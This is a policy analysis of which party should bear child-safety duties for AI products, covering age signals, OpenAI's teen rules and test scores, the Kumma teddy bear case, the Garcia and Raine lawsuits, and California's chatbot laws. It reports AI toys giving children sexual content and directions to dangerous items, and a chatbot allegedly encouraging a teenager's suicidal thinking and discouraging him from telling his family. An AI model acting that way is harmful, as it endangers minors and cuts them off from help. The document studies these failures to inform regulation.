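# Where Child Safeguards for AI Should Sit: Model Developer, Deployer, App Store, Operating System or Parent

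## Who stands between an AI model and a child

Child safeguards for AI are measures that reduce the risk of an AI product harming a user under 18. Some work inside the conversation, such as when a chatbot declines sexual roleplay or points a suicidal teenager to a crisis line. Others work outside it, such as when an app store blocks a download or a parent limits the hours of use. A chatbot, homework helper or talking toy often involves three companies, with one training the model, another running the product and a third supplying the device's software.

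The policy dispute comes from that division of labour. Jones (2025) reports in *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle* that policy circles have moved from asking whether to treat children differently from adults online to asking "who should be responsible for knowing which users are children", and what should happen when that party does not know. The five candidates are the model developer, the deployer, the operating system provider, the app store provider and the parent.

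### What each party can see and change

The model developer is the company that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Other companies usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model developer therefore receives the text of a child's messages, but the child has no account with it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that use its models, advises them to send a unique string for each end user, and to hash any email address or username first, which scrambles it irreversibly. OpenAI can then trace repeated abuse to one user without learning who the user is, but the string does not tell it the user's age.

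The model developer can change how the model behaves in every product that uses it. It also sets the terms of access for other companies and can cut them off. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the Singapore maker of an AI teddy bear that had talked with researchers about sex and lighting matches, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

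The deployer is the company that offers the product to the public. California law calls it the operator. Many statutes and policy papers call it the "developer" because it develops the app, so it can be confused with the company that trained the model. The deployer sees the account, the birthdate the user typed (true or false), the hours of use and the conversation history. If the product is a companion chatbot, one that simulates a continuing personal relationship, the deployer also writes the character. It decides what the chatbot remembers, when it sends notifications, what it filters out and whether minors may use it at all. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that only the deployer can make many of the most important changes, because it controls how the product works.

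The operating system provider controls the software that the device runs on, such as iOS, Android or Windows. It holds whatever age someone entered when setting up the device, and it can pass that age on to apps or stop an app from running. It cannot see much of what happens inside an app. Winecoff and Cooper note that it can therefore only block or allow an app as a whole. For example, it cannot disable flirtation while keeping the homework functions.

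The app store provider distributes other companies' apps. It sees the customer's account and purchases, and whatever the app's maker has declared about the app. It can refuse to list an app, give it an adult rating or block a download. Much of this depends on the maker's honesty. A store could test how apps treat minors before listing them, but Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, doubt that this would work across millions of apps. The store would be judging software it did not write, and an app could pass review and behave differently afterwards.

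The parent is usually the only one of the five who knows the child's age without asking. Through parental controls such as Apple's Screen Time or Google's Family Link, a parent can limit which apps and sites a device opens. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, consider such controls effective if the parent sets them up correctly and does not give in to pressure to remove them. The parent cannot see what the child and the chatbot write to each other unless the deployer builds a way to show it or the parent reads the chat on the child's device.

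Any of the four companies may also hire an age verification provider, a firm that checks ages. Yoti, a British provider, offers eleven methods. These providers do not control the product.

### One company in several roles

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT, where it has users' accounts and histories. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes how the company uses this data to predict each user's age, then applies stricter model instructions and removes advertising for users it predicts are teenagers. When another company builds on its models, OpenAI supplies rules and tools instead. In March 2026 it published teen-safety policies on subjects such as romantic roleplay and dangerous challenges, which other companies can feed into a classifier, a program that sorts content into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI's *Helping developers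 build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which announced the policies, calls them a starting point and says that the companies building products are best placed to understand their products' risks.

Google trains the Gemini models, runs its own chatbot, controls Android and operates the Google Play store. Apple controls both iOS and the App Store. Elsewhere, separate firms hold these roles, and a phone can come from one manufacturer, run another company's operating system and get its apps from a third company's store. A rule that works when Google or Apple holds two roles may leave a gap when different companies hold them.

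### Establishing age, sending the signal, acting on it

Age-based protection takes three steps. First, someone has to establish whether the user is a minor. Second, the result, usually an age range, has to be sent to the party that can act on it, in a message called the age signal. Third, that party has to change the product or refuse access. One company can do all three, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Alternatively, an operating system provider can establish the user's age once and send the signal to every app that asks. This spares the user repeated checks, but the deployer still has to act on the signal.

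There are four common ways to establish age:

- Self-declaration: the user ticks a box or types a birthdate, and nobody checks it.
- Document verification: the user shows an official document, or a bank or other institution that has already seen one vouches for the user's age.
- Estimation: software predicts the user's age from a face, a voice or another bodily feature.
- Inference: software guesses the user's age from behaviour, such as what the user writes or watches.

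All four make errors or shut some people out, and they suit different parties. Inference needs a history of use, so it suits a chatbot company with long-standing accounts but helps little on a first visit. Documents can be checked once at device setup, but many 14-year-olds have none. Parents can also vouch for a child's age. Lueks and colleagues count parental control as a form of age assurance, since the parent in effect supplies the age. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish the two because a parent chooses to install controls and decides what suits that particular child, whereas age assurance applies a uniform standard whether or not the parent acts.

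*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of products that guess age from the voice, points out that later safeguards do not activate when the system fails to recognise a minor. Its experiments also showed that a model's yes-or-no answer to a question about the speaker's age can disagree with the age the same model estimates, so the result may depend on how the deployer phrases the question.

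### Safer defaults, gatekeeping and design

Once a party knows that a user is a minor, it can apply safer defaults or gatekeeping. Safer defaults are settings that protect minors while still letting them use the service, such as no notifications at night or no romantic roleplay. Gatekeeping blocks an app, purchase or service by age, or until a parent consents. Gatekeeping suits products that are adult throughout, and a store or operating system can do it without understanding the product in detail. Safer defaults suit general-purpose chatbots, which a teenager may use for homework and much else, but they have to be set by someone who can change the product itself. Rescorla and colleagues add that minors have less reason to lie about their age when telling the truth means losing a few features rather than the whole service.

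Some protections don't require knowing a user's age. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends that companion products drop some of their human-like cues, make clear what the system is and respond properly to signs of self-harm, abuse or grooming. These changes would also protect a 14-year-old who claimed to be 25. However, adults would get the altered product too, and some of them will have wanted the original. The strictest version of this approach treats every user as a child unless the user proves otherwise, which is already an option under British data protection rules.

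The incident data cannot show who should make such changes, because the researchers did not record which company trained or ran each system. They propose giving model developers broad duties and deployers duties tied to the context of use. They took this split from earlier writing on governance.

### A 14-year-old and a companion app

Suppose a 14-year-old with an iPhone wants a companion app. A small company runs the app and pays a larger one for access to its model.

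The chain begins when someone sets up the phone. If a parent creates the account and enters the right birthdate, Apple knows the child's age and the parent can restrict apps. If the child sets up the phone alone and enters a false birth year, every later step that relies on Apple uses the wrong age. Texas is an exception because Apple began checking ages there in June 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas*).

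The app store can act next, when a child tries to download the app. Apple now asks app makers whether their app enables dating, with real people or with AI companions, so that it can set the age rating (Moon, 2026, *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps*). Romantic virtual companions get an 18+ rating, and every app maker must answer by January 12, 2027 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*). If Apple has the child's true birthdate and the app maker answers honestly, Apple can refuse the download or ask the parent to decide. If the company describes its romantic companion as a storytelling app, Apple may let a child download it even when it knows the child is 14.

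When the child opens the app, the deployer can ask iOS for the user's age range. The app names up to three age thresholds and receives an age band, never a date of birth (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Declared Age Range*). With thresholds of 13, 16 and 18, the answer for this child would be 13 to 15. Google has a counterpart, the Age Signals API, which it planned to offer worldwide before the end of 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Google Play is expanding age confirmation tools for app developers*).

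The deployer now knows roughly how old the child is, and it can refuse service, switch to safer defaults or do nothing. Companies differ widely in how they respond. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the published policies of six romantic AI platforms. Replika and Nomi said that their services were for adults and that they might delete underage accounts, but described no way of finding them. The Chinese platform Maoxiang locked any user it identified as a minor into a restricted mode. Users identified as minors by a real-name check could not leave that mode until they turned 18. The comparison did not test whether the platforms followed their policies.

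Then the child types a message. The deployer sends it to the model developer, usually with instructions about the character the model should play, and shows the child the reply. The model developer does not learn the child's age unless the deployer includes it. It can still train the model to refuse certain content to everyone, scan for signs of abuse and suspend the deployer. If the child mentions a ninth-grade teacher, both companies have a clue to the child's age, and either could act on it. Apple and the parent knew the child's age from the beginning, but they do not see the conversation.

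If the same child opens the companion's website in a browser, there is no download, so the app store has no rating to apply and no point at which to ask a parent. Apple still holds the birthdate, but this helps only if the browser passes on an age signal and the website uses it. Alternatively, the site can label itself as adult and the browser can block it, though the browser alone cannot offer a milder version. Without either arrangement, the deployer has to ask the child's age, unless the child logs in to an account whose age range the deployer already has from the app. The parent can still block the site on this phone, and the model developer's position does not change.

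### Routes that skip some of the parties

If a family shares a parent's account on a computer, the operating system's age signal gives the parent's age even when the child is using it. App stores also have less control on desktop computers, because people routinely install software from elsewhere. About 70 percent of desktop users run the Chrome browser, and Rescorla and colleagues note that most of them downloaded it themselves. Android phones also allow apps from outside the official store.

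Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer plays no part in the daily running of products built on it. The developer receives no messages to scan and cannot cut off a user's access. Its influence is limited to the training it did before release and any safety tools it publishes with the model. A deployer may still stand between the model and a child. But when a teenager runs the model on a home computer, there is no deployer either, which leaves the parent and, in principle, the company behind the operating system.

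Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) describes AI toys as physical products with voice chatbots that connect to the internet. A toy needs no age check, since its manufacturer knows it is for children and a parent normally buys it. The company that supplies the model may not know that children will use it.

To test how AI companies screen customers, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, signed up with five of them. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. OpenAI and Meta bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and OpenAI has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe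 in their toys. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys on sale whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

Toymakers do not always take on that responsibility. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests of seven chatbot toys, two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

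It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a ban, a model developer's strongest sanction, is being enforced. The toymaker FoloToy still advertises access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI says its ban on the company stands. FoloToy may be making a false claim, may have opened a new account under another name, or may be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which a ban cannot block. OpenAI did not clarify the matter when PIRG asked.

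## The case for duties on model developers

PIRG's testers built their simulated AI teddy bear in minutes. A company that can launch a product that quickly may never write its own child-safety rules. If it doesn't, the child's protection depends on the model's default behavior, and only the company that trained the model can change those defaults for every customer at once.

A few companies supply the models behind many apps, toys and homework helpers. When one of them trains its model to refuse something, the refusal applies in every product built on that model, including those whose makers gave no thought to children. Otherwise each deployer has to build the same protection separately. When OpenAI released its teen-safety policies, Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that companies building on AI models are often "starting from scratch" and that shared policies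 give them a minimum to work from. The researchers who analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children also wanted broad duties on model developers.

Model developers' control of training strengthens the case, since they choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward. A deployer can add instructions and filters, but it cannot change what the model learned from.

### Training data and written rules

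Before training a model, its developer can use software to search the collected text and images for material the model should not learn from. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company removes child sexual abuse material from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The aim is to keep the model from ever acquiring the ability to produce such material.

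Filtering does not guarantee this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026, says only that the company's classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of such material. A model that has learned to depict children and has separately learned about sex may also be able to combine the two. Developers therefore also train their models to refuse.

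The refusals follow written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Only OpenAI can set root rules, and no customer or user can override them. OpenAI also sets system rules, but it can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age. Instructions from the deployer, which OpenAI calls the "developer", rank next, followed by the user's requests. Guidelines rank last, and even hints in the context can override them.

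A rule's rank determines whether a careless deployer can override it. If a toymaker tells the model to play a character with no limits, a root rule still applies, but a guideline about tone does not. In March 2026 OpenAI described this arrangement as a relatively small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that customers and users can change. It also acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

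In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and should encourage the teenager to turn to people offline. It should not condescend to teenagers or treat them as adults, and it should be open about what they can expect from it. It should take extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

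OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026, when it launched a teenage version of its chatbot. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI wrote the rules for ChatGPT, which it runs itself and where it can estimate a user's age. A teenager who uses another company's app built on an OpenAI model is not guaranteed the same protections.

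OpenAI also gives its models extra safety training for teenage users, and since August 2026 it has published scores for how well they follow the rules for teenagers. The company tests the model alone, without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT, on difficult cases from real use. A score of 1 would mean the model never broke the rules.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
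|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to about 0.81, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the older ones, which suggests that the test set is small. The new models still failed nearly one in five of the hard cases about eating disorders. A deployer using such a model without ChatGPT's filters would have to catch those answers itself.

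### Classifiers

A classifier can inspect the user's message before the model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. For uploaded images, OpenAI uses hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. OpenAI also uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Human reviewers see a case only after a classifier has flagged it.

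Deployers can add classifiers too. OpenAI offers them a moderation service that screens text for sexual content involving minors, although it warns that the service does not replace dedicated detection tools. Deployers can also apply OpenAI's teen-safety policies to filter conversations as they happen or review them afterwards.

It is uncertain how much all this protects children. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI. They found that researchers had proposed countermeasures for most of the risks but had built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical accuracy rather than whether children came to less harm. The review also cites a 2025 study of conversations between young people and generative AI, in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations.

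### Sexual content involving children

Some content is wrong whoever asks for it. In the *Model Spec*, sexual content involving minors is the only category that the model must never produce, even if the user supplies the material and asks only for a translation or summary. The rule allows sex education and non-graphic accounts of abuse, so a victim can still talk about what happened.

The model developer is the best party to enforce a ban on generating sexual images of children. It does not need to know the user's age, because the rule is the same for all ages. Adults lose little, since American law already forbids creating or possessing such images, and no deployer has a legitimate reason to ask for an exception. Only the developer can keep the images out of the training data.

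This ban mostly protects the children in the images, or those whom an abuser might groom, rather than children who use the AI. It therefore does nothing for a teenager who is becoming dependent on a companion chatbot.

The model alone is not reliable, even on sexual content involving minors. On hard test cases, three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.829, 0.991 and 0.939, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.922. A deployer cannot assume that the protection stays the same when the developer updates the model. OpenAI has also seen users upload abuse images and ask for a written description, or include such images in a fictional roleplay.

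The law makes these weaknesses harder to find. OpenAI says it cannot lawfully use even simulated abuse material to probe its models, because creating such material is illegal. It has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would give companies legal protection for responsible detection and reporting.

### Customer terms and the Kumma teddy bear

Model developers can also bind their customers by contract. OpenAI's rules for businesses bar tools aimed at minors from allowing the creation of sexually explicit or suggestive content. They also prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm or violence, encouraging unhealthy dieting and promoting dangerous challenges. The customer is responsible for ensuring that its users obey the law. Google is stricter and bans products for minors, so the limits on a toymaker depend on which supplier it picks and whether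 that supplier checks compliance.

When OpenAI sees a customer's user trying to create or upload abuse material, it notifies the customer and gives it a chance to ban the user. If the customer fails to deal with a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the customer. OpenAI also has an investigations team that looks for banned people who try to return through new accounts.

The final sanction was used in the case of a teddy bear called Kumma. Its maker, FoloToy, ran it on an OpenAI model and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, marketed it as a friendly companion for children. When PIRG tested the bear for its 2025 report on toy safety, it told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. The news agency AFP reports that when the researchers brought up "kink", Kumma went into detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences. Other conversations lasted up to an hour and became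 more graphic.

PIRG's researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to raise the subject or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. But they were surprised that the toy kept introducing new explicit topics, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

Sources differ on when OpenAI imposed the suspension. PIRG announced it on November 14, 2025, but OPB reported on November 20 that it had happened "earlier this week". In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI confirmed the suspension and said that its rules against exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors apply to every customer of its API. By November 19, CNN was reporting that sales of the bear had stopped.

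FoloToy kept Kumma going after losing access to OpenAI. According to AFP, the company's website listed Kumma as now running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy also still advertises OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was able to cut off Kumma, an unsafe toy, but only after outside testers had found the problem. OpenAI said that it monitors customers, but did not suggest that its monitoring had caught Kumma first. The toymaker could then get around the cutoff by switching suppliers. R.J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's report, called the removal of one product a good step but "far from a systemic fix". A legal duty on model developers would prevent this workaround only if it bound ByteDance as well as OpenAI.

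### What the model developer cannot see

Few people would object if a chatbot on an adult's laptop explained where a household keeps its matches, but the same answer from a toy is dangerous. Whether a reply is safe often depends on who is asking and in what product, and a model developer that sells access through an API seldom knows either. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that a model accessed through its API cannot tell whether there is any user besides the customer, or what that user sees.

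A deployer usually sends the conversation so far with each request, so the model can take it into account. The model does not receive the notification that brought a child back to the app at midnight, or the cartoon face that the app gives the character.

Model developers could find out more about whether minors use products built on their models. Anthropic asked PIRG's testers whether their product was for minors, and a developer that doesn't ask has a weaker claim that it could not have known. A developer could also accept an age signal from the deployer and switch the model to rules for teenagers like those OpenAI already applies in ChatGPT. When it has too little information to tell a user's age, it could treat the user as a minor, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

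Under that last option, adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to prove their age, and some teenagers still pass as adults. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A model developer would make more mistakes with another company's customers, because it has no accounts or long histories to estimate their age from.

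Long conversations are a problem even when the model has all the context. In OpenAI's tests, a simulated user pushes the model over many turns. On self-harm, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed the rules, compared with 96.7 percent for its predecessor, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and it is looking into the discrepancy. A deployer can also limit this risk by capping session length or requiring breaks, neither of which depends on the model behaving well late in a conversation.

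### Open weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on customer terms, classifiers on its own servers or cutting off access. Anyone with the skill can also train the model further and weaken its refusals.

OpenAI argues that openness and safety go together, and it publishes a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard that other companies can run alongside its open-weight models. But deployers can choose not to use it. OpenAI also says its published teen-safety policies do not include all of its internal safeguards, so companies that adopt them start with fewer safeguards than ChatGPT has.

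Filtering the training data should outlast the other measures, because a user who downloads the model cannot switch the filtering off. To undo it, the user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. A child-safety duty on companies that release open weights would therefore achieve most if it applied to the filtering of training data.

### The cost to adults

Strict rules in the model would also bind adults, such as novelists who write about sex or violence. OpenAI reports that many users and customers supported a "grown-up mode" after it published the first *Model Spec* in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI tries to limit root rules to those it considers necessary across the whole range of users. It also says that companies imposing overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. That may be true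 of adults choosing between products, but it is no reason to expect the market to favour what is safest for teenagers.

Model developers can reply that only a few rules need to apply to everyone and the rest can vary with age. OpenAI's rule against erotica is a system rule, so OpenAI can relax it for adults, but deployers cannot do so on their own. In ChatGPT, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18.

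A more protective version would start every product on the teenage settings and let a deployer lift them after confirming that its users are adults. Some deployers would lie about this, as some app makers may lie to an app store, but a false statement would breach the contract and give the model developer grounds to end the deployer's access.

Saha and colleagues doubt that adults would lose as much as this objection assumes. They argue that systems which adequately protect the users least able to protect themselves tend to make everyone safer, and that many adults might value the same controls. Their argument is more convincing for break reminders and crisis referrals than for limits on fiction.

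### Component makers and Garcia v. Character Technologies

So far, most of these safeguards are voluntary. A court could make them a matter of liability by holding a model's supplier responsible for harm done by someone else's product. One American case came close to testing this. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The defendants included Character Technologies, which ran the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

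Google did not run the app, but the families' lawyers claimed that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed its underlying technology at Google while working on the conversational model LaMDA. According to Fortune (2026), the two left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. Google hired them back in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The deal came after Setzer's death, so the claim that Google had helped to build the product he used had to rest on Google's earlier contributions.

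Under American product-liability law, a company that supplies a part is generally liable if the part itself is defective, or if the company took a substantial role in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Google argued that the complaint identified no Google part inside the app and no substantial role in its assembly.

In May 2025 the court let the claim proceed. Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, explains that the judge relied on the allegation that the app "was designed and developed on Google's architecture" because Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done any of this. The court also declined at that point to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

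In one respect, the theory fits a company that sells access to its model. The model writes every reply, so the company could hardly deny that its part is in the product. But the court located the alleged defects in the design of the app, which the deployer controls. Some of the features that troubled Garcia were also part of the app's design, such as chatbot memory, which she told the Senate Judiciary Committee "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). A family suing a model's supplier would probably have to show either that the model itself was defective, for example because it continued a sexual roleplay with a user who had said he was 14, or that the supplier had helped to design the app.

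Google and Character.AI agreed to settle on January 7, 2026, before any jury considered these questions. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that the companies settled five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, all on confidential terms.

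Families have also sued OpenAI, including the parents of a 16-year-old boy who allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. Those cases are unlikely to establish when a component maker is liable, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs ChatGPT.

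## The case for duties on the company that runs the product

Supporters of deployer duties start with the design of the app, as the judge in Garcia's case did. In their July 2026 brief, Winecoff and Cooper argue that the companies offering social media, AI chatbots and similar services create the conditions in which young people come to harm. They want the law to hold those companies responsible for youth safety, even when another firm determines which users are children.

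Winecoff and Cooper compare the deployer to a restaurant, which depends on farmers and distributors but still has to serve safe food. The restaurant manages that risk by choosing suppliers carefully, writing contracts, carrying out audits and buying insurance. Similarly, a deployer could buy age checks from a specialist, use an age signal from the phone or do the checks itself, and it would be responsible for the result in each case. They add that a law requiring one particular source of age information would lock in today's technology and weaken the incentive to build something better.

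The brief applies the comparison to age checks, but it also fits the model. Before launch, a deployer can test several models with simulated teenage users, pick the safest and write its own requirements into the contract. But it cannot inspect the training data, and the supplier may update the model without warning. Farmers and distributors also have food-safety duties, so the analogy does not justify excusing model developers.

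One worry is that every small app would have to check ages, which would cost money and spread sensitive data across thousands of companies. Winecoff and Cooper reply that the law could cover only services that have many users or pose the greatest risks to young people. A companion app with a few thousand teenage users could be covered because of its risks, while most calculator and recipe apps would be exempt.

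### Raine v. OpenAI

California's newest chatbot law grew out of a case in which one company both developed the model and deployed it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued and nobody alerted his parents.

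The flagged messages matter most for deciding who should hold the duty. Unlike a company that only supplies a model, OpenAI had Adam's account, months of his conversations and, if the complaint is right, hundreds of warnings.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers after the family accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach".

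Similar suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three new cases against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and that many of their claims resemble those they had recently settled with Meta.

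These cases rely mostly on general law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims as defective chatbot design, failure to warn users and parents, negligence, and deceptive marketing. Under these claims, a court decides after a child has been hurt whether the company took enough care, while a statute can set out beforehand what the company must do.

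### California's first attempt, SB 243

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes it as the first chatbot law with protections written for minors. Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California must tell users that it is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis lines. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

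The rules for minors were modest. If an operator knew a user was a minor, it had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. An operator that never asked its users' ages could say it did not know. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill before it passed.

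On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom warned that this could amount to an unintended ban, since few companies could promise that a chatbot would never encourage such behaviour.

### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

The legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Eight Democrats and one Republican sponsored it, and the state Senate passed an earlier, amended version 39 to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The bill became law in September, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) defines a child as anyone under 18.

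An operator can no longer rely on not knowing a user's age. It must either determine the age, normally from the age signal that another California law requires operating systems to send, or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option can relax the default limits for a user only if it actually knows that the user is an adult.

Operators that admit children have to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment covers four "covered harms":

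- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm;
- highly offensive and unlawful intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must then take and document steps that "reasonably mitigate" each risk it finds. An August draft also required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of these harms to a minor. Legislators removed that duty three days before the Assembly's final vote, so the enacted law requires a sound process and specific safeguards but does not guarantee a safe result.

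The crisis rules are more detailed than those in SB 243. If a conversation suggests suicide or self-harm, the operator must refer the child to a crisis service. If it concludes that the threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. After notifying a parent, or learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, the operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records would help a family like the Raines prove its case, but the company would also be storing some of the most sensitive things a child has ever written.

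By default, a child can chat for up to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory across conversations are off, although operators may give 16- and 17-year-olds some memory if they build guardrails around it. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to turn off access altogether.

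The daily limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches two hours on one company's app can open another company's app and start again.

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively or asking the child to buy things to keep the relationship going. The chatbot must not discourage the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern, which is close to what Adam's parents say ChatGPT did.

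Independent auditors must first check compliance by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, it could owe as much as $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the other safeguards in the product itself, not over a skipped risk assessment or audit.

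SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules on known minors without setting a separate date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so the old rules seem to lapse six months before the new ones begin.

### The GUARD Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with 19 other senators from both parties. The version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate would require companies to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proves they are an adult, and new users would have to do the same. A typed birthdate would not be enough on its own, and companies would have to check again periodically.

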